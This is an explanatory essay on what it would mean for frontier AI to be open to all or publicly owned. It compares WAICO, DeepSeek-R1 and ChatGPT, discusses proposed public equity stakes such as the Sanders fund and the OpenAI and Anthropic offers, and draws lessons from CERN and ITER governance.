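# What it would take for a frontier AI project to be open to everyone and publicly owned

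## What "open to everyone" can mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and nearly everyone else uses them as a customer. Governments, companies and volunteer projects have promised that powerful AI will be open to every country or every person, or that the public will own it.

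A project open to all states lets any government join, while one open to all users lets any person or firm use the model. Public ownership is a separate promise that gives the public, usually through a state, legal rights over the asset itself. The satellite navigation system GPS is publicly owned and open to all users, but not to all states. The United States owns and runs it, and anyone with a receiver can use the civilian signal without asking, but no other country has a vote on it. Until May 2000, the American military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and foreign users had no say in that decision.

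### How a model is made and run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights are random at first. To train the model, engineers run text through the program as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The program predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in a way that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the engineers stop and save the weights as a file. To run the model, an operator loads that file into the memory of specialised chips and repeats the arithmetic for every token of the answer, without changing the weights.

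Training a model and running it both need compute, meaning chips and machine time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight in use for each token of text, and running takes about two. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks on 2,048 chips. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about 2 × 37 billion × 1,000, or 7.4 × 10¹³, operations, so training used as much arithmetic as about 44 billion such answers. The largest training runs since then have been far bigger.

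Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, changes the model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek trained V3 further to make R1, a model for step-by-step reasoning, and put the extra cost at about $294,000, compared with some $5.6 million for V3. Neither figure covers research or failed experiments. Anyone who has the weights can therefore change a model cheaply, including its safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful acts. People without the weights depend on hosted access, where the model stays on its operator's computers and the operator can monitor, charge for or end their use.

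### The wording of the promises

The broadest current promise to states comes with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, paraphrases the founding agreement's aim as an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment for AI development" in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The official summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), contains neither "open" nor "non-discriminatory". It gives the aim as keeping AI developing "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction for the benefit of all humanity". Even SESEC's version applies "open" only to the environment for AI development,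 not to a model, a data centre or a sum of money.

Chinese diplomacy has used similar adjectives before, but to describe different things. In 2023 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for an open, just and effective governance mechanism in its Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*). In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote resolution 78/311, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. China had led the drafting. The resolution uses the language of openness and non-discrimination to describe the business environment, meaning the terms on which firms buy and sell across borders. Chinese firms have faced American export controls on advanced chips since 2022, so for China this is largely a demand about trade. Like other General Assembly resolutions on such subjects, the resolution is only a recommendation, and governments are not obliged to follow it.

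Speakers at the Shanghai launch also meant different things by openness. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presented WAICO as a step towards making AI "an international public good that benefits all". UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that "Every nation needs a seat at the table". The first is about sharing benefits and the second is about taking part in decisions, and a country could have either without the other.

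OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, treats "everyone" as the people who should benefit from artificial general intelligence. According to a summary in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, OpenAI commits to using its influence over the technology to benefit all of humanity and avoid concentrating power. OpenAI keeps that influence under the Charter. It also commits to publishing research, within limits that safety and security may set. A second editor has not yet checked the AGORA summary.

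AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* announces a citizens' project in which contributors will assemble an AI product entirely from open-source components. "Owned" is used loosely here. An open-source licence lets anybody copy and change the code, but the copyright normally stays with whoever wrote it. That permission is very valuable, but it gives the public no claim on the project's income and no power to direct the people who maintain it.

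### Six things that can be open or closed

Six questions sort these promises.

- Membership: who may join the body that runs the project?
- Use: who may put the model to work, at what price and on what conditions?
- The published model: can outsiders download the weights and keep them?
- Decisions: who settles what the project builds, releases and stops?
- Benefits: who receives the income, the services and the skills?
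- Information: what can outsiders find out about money, training data, safety tests and accidents?

Joining an AI organization may not give a member access to computing power and AI models. At WAICO's first summit, a delegate from Iran, a founding member, asked in his speech for "fair, non-discriminatory, and affordable access" to both, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. His request suggests that membership had not already provided this access.

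Support for open source does not guarantee a published model. The Russian news agency Interfax, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*, lists encouraging an open-source ecosystem among WAICO's functions. SESEC describes much the same function, as does *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a regional association of communications authorities. None of the three mentions a duty on any member to publish weights.

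A project can share its benefits with people without giving them a say in its decisions. Beijing has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and is to give 30 countries a weather-warning system called MAZU, according to Сытник's column *Интеллектуальное большинство* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. These are useful, but they are one government's gifts, and the recipients have no evident right to have them renewed. Openness also covers information, which founders most easily forget. Сытник notes that the WAICO agreement lets the organisation accept money from states, companies and private persons but requires no public register of what it receives. She would judge the organisation by whether its members come to share resources, influence over standards and rights to joint results, and she gives little weight to the number of members.

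### Public goods and club goods

Economists use "public good" more narrowly than Xinhua does. A public good, such as street lighting, is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others out at a reasonable cost. A club good, such as a private swimming pool, can also be shared without being used up, at least until it gets crowded, but non-members can be kept out. Both terms apply regardless of who owns the good.

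In 1965 the economist James Buchanan worked out how large a club should be, and a simple version of his reasoning fits AI well. Suppose n members split the cost F of a facility equally. Each pays F/n and also bears a crowding cost c(n), which grows with membership. Adding one more member saves each of the others about F/n² but adds c′(n) in crowding, so the members do best to stop admitting people when F/n² = c′(n).

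For a published file, c′(n) is practically zero. The weights of V3 or R1 come to roughly 700 gigabytes, which take about an hour and a half to download on a fast connection, and downloading them doesn't affect anyone else's copy. By this measure, excluding people never helps those who already have the file. Exclusion also soon becomes impractical, because the publisher cannot recall the file once thousands of people hold copies. The file is therefore close to a public good, though a licence can still forbid some uses. Running a model of this size, however, requires a server with several hundred gigabytes of chip memory.

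The formula leaves two objections unanswered. First, if nobody can be kept out, nobody has to pay F/n, but somebody must still provide F. The usual candidates are a government, a donor or a company that earns its money elsewhere. Second, each additional user might use the model to harm the others. Anyone who believes this is claiming, in effect, that c′(n) is well above zero even for a file. Whether that is true depends on what the model can do and who the additional users are, which the formula cannot settle.

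Machine time is different, because a chip working on one person's answer is not working on another's. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, giving eight billion people one 1,000-token answer a day from a model like V3 would keep about 17,000 chips busy around the clock. It would take more in practice, because chips rarely run that efficiently when they serve answers. That is within reach of a large company. But people who use a model for long tasks can use a million tokens a day, and if everyone did, the same calculation gives 17 million chips. While there is spare capacity, machine time is a club good, which the operator can share widely behind a login. Once the machines are fully used, it becomes a private good, and the operator has to raise the price, make people wait or refuse them.

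Weights that a company keeps private fall in between. They are as non-rival as a published file, but the company chooses to exclude people from them, for revenue, safety or both.

### Three projects, scored

The table has one example of each kind. WAICO is the treaty body. DeepSeek-R1 is the open-weight release. DeepSeek published its weights in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. These terms make R1 a clear example, although newer models have long overtaken it. ChatGPT, OpenAI's main product, is the hosted commercial service.

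| | WAICO | DeepSeek-R1 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Open to every state; closed to persons and firms | Nothing to join | Closed: users are customers |
| Use | No model of its own to use | Open to anyone with the hardware | Partly open: free tier, but not in every country |
| Published model | None | Open: weights anyone may download | Closed |
| Decisions | Open to member states, one vote each | Closed: DeepSeek decides | Closed: OpenAI decides |
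| Benefits | Partly open: training and aid, largely as gifts | Partly open: free commercial use; the company keeps its own income | Partly open: useful to its users; profits go to shareholders |
| Information | Partly open: published treaty text, no required register of funds | Partly open: published methods, no training data | Partly open: safety reports, no weights or full account of training |

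No column is open in every row. Some of the cells are debatable, and the WAICO column is based more on the treaty's terms than on any record. The organisation is still being set up, with 38 founding states and China the first to ratify, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Its two best scores, for membership and decisions, depend on "everyone" meaning every state. Both are closed to a person whose government doesn't listen to its people.

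The row for use is the hardest to judge because the answer depends on the user. No company can withdraw R1, which makes it more open than ChatGPT for a university, a ministry or a competing firm. But a student with a cheap phone can use ChatGPT immediately, while running R1 would require somebody else's server, on their terms.

Combining columns to fill the gaps puts two of the rows in conflict. Suppose a treaty body builds a model, gives each state a vote and publishes the weights. Until the weights are published, members can vote to change the model or stop its use. After that, they can still vote on the next model, but their votes on this one don't bind anyone who already has a copy.

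## What public ownership gives the public

Members of a treaty body get votes by joining, whereas the public of a country that owns an AI company gets its votes, if any, through shares. A share combines several rights that a company or a law can separate. Legal title is formal ownership, including the power to sell. Control rights are the power to decide what the company does, including the power to stop it. Income rights are a claim on its profits or on the proceeds of a sale.

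Ordinary stock carries all three. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that only stockholders may elect, remove and sue directors. It created a special class of shares for a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses them to choose directors. The trustees have control rights but no claim on the profits. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The American government obtained something similar to the trustees' rights in 2025, when Nippon Steel bought US Steel. The government's "golden share" lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters, but earns no dividend.

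A shareholder has no right to a copy of the model's weights or to free computing time. The public gets those only if whoever controls the project decides to provide them, so voting rights may matter more than dividends for an open project.

| Form | Legal title | Control rights | Income rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting state shareholding | State owns some shares | None | Its part of any dividend or sale |
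| Voting majority | State owns most voting shares | State can choose the board | Its part of any dividend or sale |
| Public wealth fund | Fund owns shares for the state | Depends on the fund's founding law | Legislature or fund decides who is paid |
| Company-run benefit fund | Company keeps the shares in its own entity | Company | Company chooses the recipients |
| Full state ownership | State owns everything | State | State takes all profits and bears all losses |

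Real proposals mix these forms. In the last row, the state also has to pay for the next training run, a cost that a minority shareholder can leave to others.

### The Intel stake and the 5% offer

The White House's showcase for public stakes is its August 2025 deal with the chipmaker Intel. The Biden administration had awarded Intel a grant, and Trump's officials demanded about 10% of the company in return for the money (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*). Intel put the figures at $8.9 billion for 9.9%. By July 2026, Wilkins and Tucker report, the stake was worth about five times what the government had paid, which comes to roughly $45 billion, or $130 per US resident.

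The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on nearly everything, so it has title and income rights but almost no control. Intel had suspended its dividend in 2024, a year before the deal, and without dividends taxpayers gain only when the government sells its shares.

In June 2026 President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss something similar. He described arrangements in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner", as Roll Call reported in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The companies would hand over the shares voluntarily. PYMNTS noted in *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) that nobody had settled where the earnings would go. Congress would have to vote on spending them if they went to the general Treasury, and there would be a fight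 over who ran the fund if they went to a separate one.

Trump's interest grew out of a conversation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to the same article. In April, OpenAI had published a plan for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would hold a mix of long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. In July, the Financial Times reported a more specific offer from Altman, under which OpenAI would give the government 5% of its stock at no charge through a new public vehicle. The Next Web, in *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), based that value on OpenAI's March funding round, which priced the company at $852 billion.

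Altman wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would. Axios, in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), called the talks very preliminary and mentioned Trump accounts, which are savings accounts for American children, as one possible channel. The offer would give the public income, but its voting terms aren't settled, so it is unclear whether the public would have any control. Even with votes, a 5% stake would not be enough to outvote the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI.

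### Half of every class of share

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants much more. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. The tax would give the government exactly 50% of every class of a company's shares. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part.

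The company would pay with newly issued shares. To give the state a fraction s of the company, a company with N shares must issue sN/(1 − s) new ones. A 5% stake takes about 5.3 new shares for every 100 old ones. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* works through the example of a 50% stake, which takes 100 new shares for every 100 old ones. Issuing that many would halve each old share's claim on the company without bringing in any cash. A founder with 60% of the votes would drop to 30%.

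A company that issued more shares later would owe the tax again, to keep the fund at half. Suppose a company sells a new investor 10% of itself. Without the fund, the existing owners go from 100% to 90% and lose a tenth of their holding. With the fund fixed at 50%, the existing private owners go from 50% to 40% and lose a fifth. AI companies pay for much of their computing by selling stock, so this would make every later training run more expensive for the people financing it.

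A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote the public's shares. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. At most four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Commission would also put representatives on each company's board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicts with the company's financial interests. The Commission would publish its votes every quarter.

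With exactly half of the votes, the Commission could block any decision that needs a majority of all shares, but it could not pass one if all the private shareholders voted against it. In a listed company, half would usually be enough to win because many small shareholders never vote. Citizens would not vote on these decisions directly, but would have a say through the president and Congress, as they do over any federal agency.

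The public's income rights are weaker than the publicity suggests. Sanders' office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The bill only authorises that sum. Congress would still have to appropriate it and choose between cheques, health care, housing and other uses. Dividends from Alaska's oil-funded Permanent Fund, one of the bill's models, also depend on a yearly appropriation, as the state's supreme court ruled in 2017. Alaska paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

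The fund would also need $350 billion a year, which is 5 percent of $7 trillion. Roll Call reported that Sanders told reporters the money would come from company dividends and conceded that many AI firms are not profitable. Since the fund would own half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends to all shareholders. All the companies in the S&P 500 paid about $630 billion in 2024.

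Selling shares would be another way to raise the money. Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell, though the bill provides only that no payout shall require a sale. If the fund sold 5% of its remaining holding every year to pay the public, a 50% stake would shrink to about 30% after ten years, and the public would lose its veto.

The Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee when it was introduced, and it has not advanced since (FastDemocracy, *S 4825*, 2026). Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. People also disagree about whether taking half of a company's stock is a tax or an uncompensated seizure of property, and American courts would treat the two very differently.

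### What the 69% agreed to

Press reports often cite a poll in which 69% of Americans backed public ownership of AI companies. Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 and named no outside sponsor. Its questionnaire, published in *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), shows that only half the sample, 849 people, answered the question that produced this figure. Verasight told them that a senator had proposed requiring AI companies "to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 21% supported the proposal strongly and 48% somewhat. The other 841 people read the same sentence with Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, and others reported the 69% as the result for the full sample.

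Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole survey, which implies about 4 points for each half. The five-point gap between the two versions could therefore be chance. In the version without Sanders's name, support was 82% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 59% among Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026).

The question had no "not sure" option. When Verasight offered one in the same survey, on whether government or companies should have the final say over AI safety, 35% chose it. Much of the "somewhat" support may likewise come from people who were unsure. Respondents also weren't told who would vote the shares, what the directors would have to do or where the dividends would come from. The poll is decent evidence that Americans like the idea of owning part of the AI industry, but it provides very little evidence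 about which rights they want.

### A fund that the company keeps

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it will commit 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline, Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The money could go to charities, to workers displaced by AI or directly to "specific populations". Anthropic says this and earlier commitments, including pledges by founders and employees, bring the total devoted to public purposes to roughly 20% of its shares.

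The fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Legal title to the shares would therefore stay within Anthropic, which would also choose who benefits. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, generally bars a company from voting its own shares, including through a corporation it controls, so the fund may have no votes, and the public would not cast them even if it did.

A charitable foundation would have to pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, while a limited liability company does not have to and discloses less. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that the structure permits payments to individuals that a charity could not make. He described the announcement as an intention "to do things in the future rather than an act now". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, accused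 Anthropic of courting the public while keeping control and resisting disclosure. The company has promised details on governance in the coming months. As of 20 October, the plan still needed stockholder approval, and a stock market listing was expected as early as November.

Elon Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, and promised one share of his company SpaceX to every American child. The National valued that promise at about $10.7 billion, or about $146 for each of 73 million children. It is the only one of these offers that would make individual people the legal owners, but it would spread the votes so widely that nobody could use them.

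### How much it comes to per person

Consider a company worth $1.4 trillion. That is more than the nearly $1 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic earlier in 2026, and less than the $2 trillion that Business Today, in *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, says the company is reportedly hoping for. With 342 million people in the United States and about 8.25 billion in the world, the division looks like this:

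| Stake | Value | Per US resident, once | Per person on Earth, once | Yearly payout of 5%, per US resident | Yearly payout of 5%, per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the company | $70 billion | $205 | $8.50 | $10 | $0.42 |
| 50% of the company | $700 billion | $2,050 | $85 | $102 | $4.20 |
| Sanders's estimate for the whole fund | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $850 | $1,020 | $42 |

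The fund couldn't raise the full one-off sums, which assume today's price, because selling everything would push the price down. If the public owned 5% of one company, each citizen's yearly share would be about the price of a lunch. The payments would become noticeable only if the public owned a large part of the whole industry, or if the industry became many times more valuable.

A state can collect part of a company's income without owning shares. The American federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. Of every $100 in taxable profit, $79 is left for shareholders, so the holder of a 5% stake can claim at most $3.95. Raising the tax rate from 21% to about 25% would bring in the same amount. Unlike a profits tax, though, shares can raise money while the company is still making losses, because the government can sell them at a price that reflects what investors expect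 the company to earn later.

Some members of the House of Representatives have proposed an excise tax on AI companies' tokens or revenue, at a rate that would rise automatically with unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026). Even unprofitable companies would pay it. The public would receive income without owning the companies or having a vote in them. This looks simpler than public ownership for anyone who mainly wants to pay displaced workers, but it would give the public no say in which models the companies build.

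### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when its own regulators hold the company back. Axios noted that OpenAI's offer would give the government a vested interest when it decided whether to limit the release of a model. Tom's Hardware noted that news of the offer came days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) does not reject a public fund, but warns that it would entangle the public interest with company profits and encourage the government to remove regulation.

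The temptation grows with the size of the public stake. Suppose regulators block a release and the share price falls by 10%. A government that owned 5% of a $1.4 trillion company would lose $7 billion, about a thousandth of yearly federal spending. If the same fall hit the whole industry, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payment would drop by about $100 a person, which voters would notice and complain to politicians about.

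Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, makes the opposite criticism. It argues that if the public's directors may vote against a company's financial interests, the company can hardly stay profitable, and the fund loses the wealth it was meant to share. The two criticisms can't both be fully right about the same fund, since the first expects the state to care too much about profit and the second too little, but both identify a real trade-off between control and income. The bill favours control. It requires the public's directors to protect "financial solvency", but a company can stay solvent for decades without paying a dividend.

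Supporters reply that the public needs to be represented where companies make these decisions. The LPE Project, a forum for left-leaning legal scholars, argues that board seats would let the public block harmful choices and push for better ones. Wilkins and Tucker treat this as a question of democracy and point to European firms in which governments hold shares, such as Volkswagen and Renault. The German state of Lower Saxony has about 12% of Volkswagen's capital but 20% of the votes, which is enough under a special law to block major decisions. Local jobs have benefited, but the state did not prevent the company from cheating on diesel emissions tests, even with two seats on the supervisory board.

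A government has conflicts of interest even if it owns no shares in AI companies. It wants tax revenue, growth and an advantage over rival countries, and its politicians may want campaign money from the industry. A 5% stake adds little to those pressures, so the conflict seems overstated as an objection to OpenAI's offer, at least in budgetary terms. It is a serious objection to a fund worth $7 trillion. Norway limits the problem by barring its oil fund from investing in Norwegian companies and from holding more than 10% of the votes in almost any company abroad. That wouldn't work for the United States, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

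The bill relies instead on the Commission's independence, the published votes and a ban on coordinating rival companies. The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because the Commission would give its directors at every company the same goals. The protection against removal is also uncertain, since the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from being fired by the president. A non-voting stake avoids the risk of politicians directing companies through their boards, but it leaves the financial temptation in place and gives the public no new power to counter it.

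### Which public

The bill's findings attribute AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence" and conclude that the wealth "must benefit humanity", but its payments would go only to people in the United States, about 4% of humanity. If the argument from training data is sound, it supports a Kenyan novelist's claim as much as an American novelist's. If Sanders's fund split the same money among everyone in the world, each person would get $42 a year, about a twenty-fifth of what he promises each American.

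The best reply is the practical one that Congress can tax companies within its reach and answer to American voters, while no comparable body exists for the world. A country that owns part of a company may also choose to share the benefits through cheap access, published models or aid. But none of the bill's five goals requires the Commission to consider foreigners, and most other countries cannot copy the scheme because they have no AI company worth taxing in this way.

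Part of the American public's gain would come from the public savings of other countries. MGX, a technology investor from Abu Dhabi, took part in Anthropic's latest funding round, according to The National. Norway's oil fund owns shares in Nvidia, which the tax would cover because of its AI chips. Both investors' stakes would be halved when the companies issued new stock to the American fund.

Companies have made promises that cover more people but are less firm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's April paper concentrated on the United States but called for solutions that "must ultimately be global". Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Associated Press in May that she wanted everyone around the world to share in the prosperity. Anthropic's fund could in principle pay people in any country, which the Sanders bill does not provide for, but no one could demand the payment.

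American public ownership could leave a foreign government that only wants to use a model worse off. Intel warned investors in 2025 that having the US government as a large shareholder might harm its business abroad, where it earns most of its revenue. A ministry in another country might also hesitate to use an AI service whose directors answer to the US government. Ownership shared among several states would reduce the dependence on one government, but people in the states left out would be no better off.

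## How countries join, vote and pay

States that own something together have to agree on who may join, who admits them, how to count votes, what each member pays and how a member leaves. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has had one set of rules for this since 1954, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France, has had a different set since 2007. Governments created both because none wanted to pay for the machine alone. WAICO, which has built nothing so far, admits states far more freely than either.

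### CERN: equal votes, unequal dues

Twelve European governments signed CERN's founding Convention in 1953. Each member state sends up to two delegates to the Council, where it has one vote. A country can join only if every existing member agrees, so Estonia has as much power as Germany to keep one out. The members admitted only European states until the Council dropped that limit in 2010. Israel joined in 2014, and Slovenia became the 25th member in 2025.

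A country that can't afford full membership can become an associate for as little as a tenth of the full dues. Its firms can bid for some contracts and its citizens can apply for some jobs, but it has no vote in the Council. India, Pakistan and Brazil have become associates.

Each member's dues are proportional to its national income. If the budget is B and the members' incomes add up to Y, a state with income y pays B × y/Y. The Convention uses average net national income over the three latest years with available figures. The Council can cap any member's share, originally at 25%, and can reduce a state's dues in special circumstances, such as low income per head. A state that joins late also pays towards what the others have already built.

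Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's budget and has one of the 25 votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget and the way dues are divided among members need two-thirds. In principle, the 17 smallest contributors, who together pay roughly a fifth, could pass a budget that the eight largest opposed. Delegates usually look for consensus instead, partly because the large contributors could leave.

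A member only has to give written notice to leave. Spain left in 1969, largely over the cost, and returned in 1983. Austria's science minister announced a withdrawal in 2009, but the chancellor overruled him within two weeks. A member that falls more than two years behind on its dues loses its vote, and two-thirds of all members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations.

The Convention bars CERN from military work and requires that its results be "published or otherwise made generally available". In 1993 CERN also put the software of the World Wide Web into the public domain. But outsiders have a right only to the results, so a physicist in a country with no agreement can read every paper but can't count on time at the accelerator.

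Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and had a cooperation agreement that renewed every five years unless one side gave notice. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the CERN Council suspended its observer status, and in December 2023 it confirmed that the agreement would end on 30 November 2024. Nearly 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their role in the experiments, while Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international body near Moscow, despite Ukraine's objections.

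The Council could let an agreement lapse, so it didn't have to expel anyone. An AI laboratory with the same rules could end a country's hosted access in the same way, but it couldn't take back weights it had already published.

### ITER: fixed shares and parts instead of cash

ITER's members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU takes part through Euratom, its nuclear energy community. The 2006 founding agreement lets any state or international organisation join if the Council agrees unanimously, but none has joined since.

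One obstacle to joining is the price. Europe, as host, pays five elevenths of the construction cost (about 45%), and each of the other six members pays one eleventh (about 9%). The total is commonly put at more than €20 billion, so one eleventh is at least €1.8 billion, whatever the size of the member's economy. A newcomer would also have to negotiate a share with seven members that have already divided up the work.

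The Council decides some matters unanimously, including the appointment of the director-general. On most others it seeks consensus and, if that fails, votes with weights that reflect each member's contribution. If the weights matched the construction shares exactly, Europe would need one other member's support for a majority, and the other six could outvote Europe only if they all voted together.

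Members make about nine tenths of their construction contributions in kind, delivering parts instead of cash. The partners agreed in advance how much credit each part earns, and a member that spends more than that pays the extra cost. Governments like this because the money goes to their own industries and their engineers learn to make the parts. Six of the seven members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, although buying it all from one or two suppliers would have been simpler.

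The parts then have to fit together. Europe and South Korea divided the nine sectors of the reactor's steel vessel between them. In 2022 engineers found that the edges of sectors already delivered were too misshapen to weld together as planned, so the sectors needed repairs. The director-general could not simply change supplier or move money from one country's part to another's, because the members controlled most of the suppliers and most of the money. In 2006 the partners expected construction to cost about €5 billion and operation to start in 2016. In 2024 management proposed starting research in 2034 and added about €5 billion to the cost.

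Contributions in kind explain only part of this. Nobody had built such a machine before, the pandemic closed factories, and the early estimates were too low. But an outside management review in 2013 had also already found serious faults in how the project was organised. An AI project could repeat the problem on a smaller scale if members offered time in their own data centres instead of cash. Engineers would have to train one model on different chips in different countries, and any member could switch off the part it hosted.

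ITER's rules on inventions favour members. A member that invents something while building ITER must license it to the other members, free of royalties, for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them a licence for commercial fusion, but may charge for it. Non-members get the scientific results once the inventors have had time to apply for patents, but they have no right to the licences. The equivalent for an AI model would be weights that every member may use and alter, but that non-members can only read about.

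Any ITER member except the host can withdraw once the agreement has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of construction costs. Britain, which had taken part through Euratom, lost its place after leaving the EU and decided in 2023 not to return. Russia is still a member, and it shipped a nine-metre ring magnet to France in late 2022, the same year that CERN suspended Russia's observer status. The ITER partners needed the magnet, so a break with Russia would have done much more harm to ITER than to CERN.

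### Five states and one budget

Suppose states A, B, C, D and E have national incomes of 20, 5, 3, 1 and 1 trillion dollars. They set up an AI laboratory with a budget of $3 billion a year and split the cost using CERN's formula, so each pays 0.01% of its national income. A pays $2 billion, B $500 million, C $300 million, and D and E $100 million each. Each state's influence over decisions, however, depends on how they count votes.

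| Voting rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | Any three states | Any three states |
| One vote each, two-thirds | Any four states | Any two states |
| Votes in proportion to dues | A alone | A alone |
| Double majority: most states and most of the dues | A with any two others | A alone, or any three of the others |

If each country has one vote, C, D and E can together decide how to spend the whole budget, although they pay only a sixth of it. If votes are proportional to dues, A has two-thirds of them and can win every vote alone. Intelsat, a treaty body that ran communications satellites, linked votes to investment in this way. Requiring a majority of both countries and dues gives A a veto but not control, since A needs two partners to pass anything.

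In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power. They list the states in every possible order, add them to a coalition one by one, and count how often each state's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Under the double majority, A's arrival does this whenever it comes third, fourth or fifth, which is 60% of the time. The other four states split the rest equally, at 10% each. A's power is then close to its 67% share of the cost, but B pays five times as much as D for the same power.

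The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but money makes some more likely than others. A could win the votes of D and E by quietly refunding their dues. This would cost A $200 million a year, a tenth of what it already pays, and give it control without any change to the rules.

A cap on dues is another way to limit A's power. If no state may pay more than half, A pays $1.5 billion, and the other four together pay $1.5 billion instead of $1 billion. If votes are proportional to dues, A can then block a decision but not pass one alone. CERN's original cap of 25% would be far too low here, because A, B and C would each pay $750 million, and D and E would each pay $375 million, nearly four times their normal dues.

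Open admission changes the result again. If ten more states joined, each with an income of 0.1 trillion, they would together pay about 3% of the budget but hold ten of the fifteen votes, enough to pass any ordinary decision. A could prevent this if admitting a new member required a unanimous vote, a protection that CERN's large contributors have. A body that promises to admit everyone, gives all members equal votes and charges by income depends on A's willingness to keep paying when it is outvoted.

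A could also leave, and the other four would then have to triple their dues to keep the same budget. So they will probably take A's wishes seriously under any of these rules, even those that give A only one vote in five.

### What WAICO's members have agreed to

China's economy produces roughly two-thirds of the combined output of WAICO's members at market exchange rates, so WAICO already has a member like state A. WAICO gives each member one vote and places almost no restrictions on joining, a combination CERN's founders avoided.

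Any state can join the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to SESEC. The Tehran Times says the agreement sets no conditions on political systems or values. Chinese officials had promised open membership from the start. *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, in Outlook Business, reports that the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu described membership as open to any willing government.

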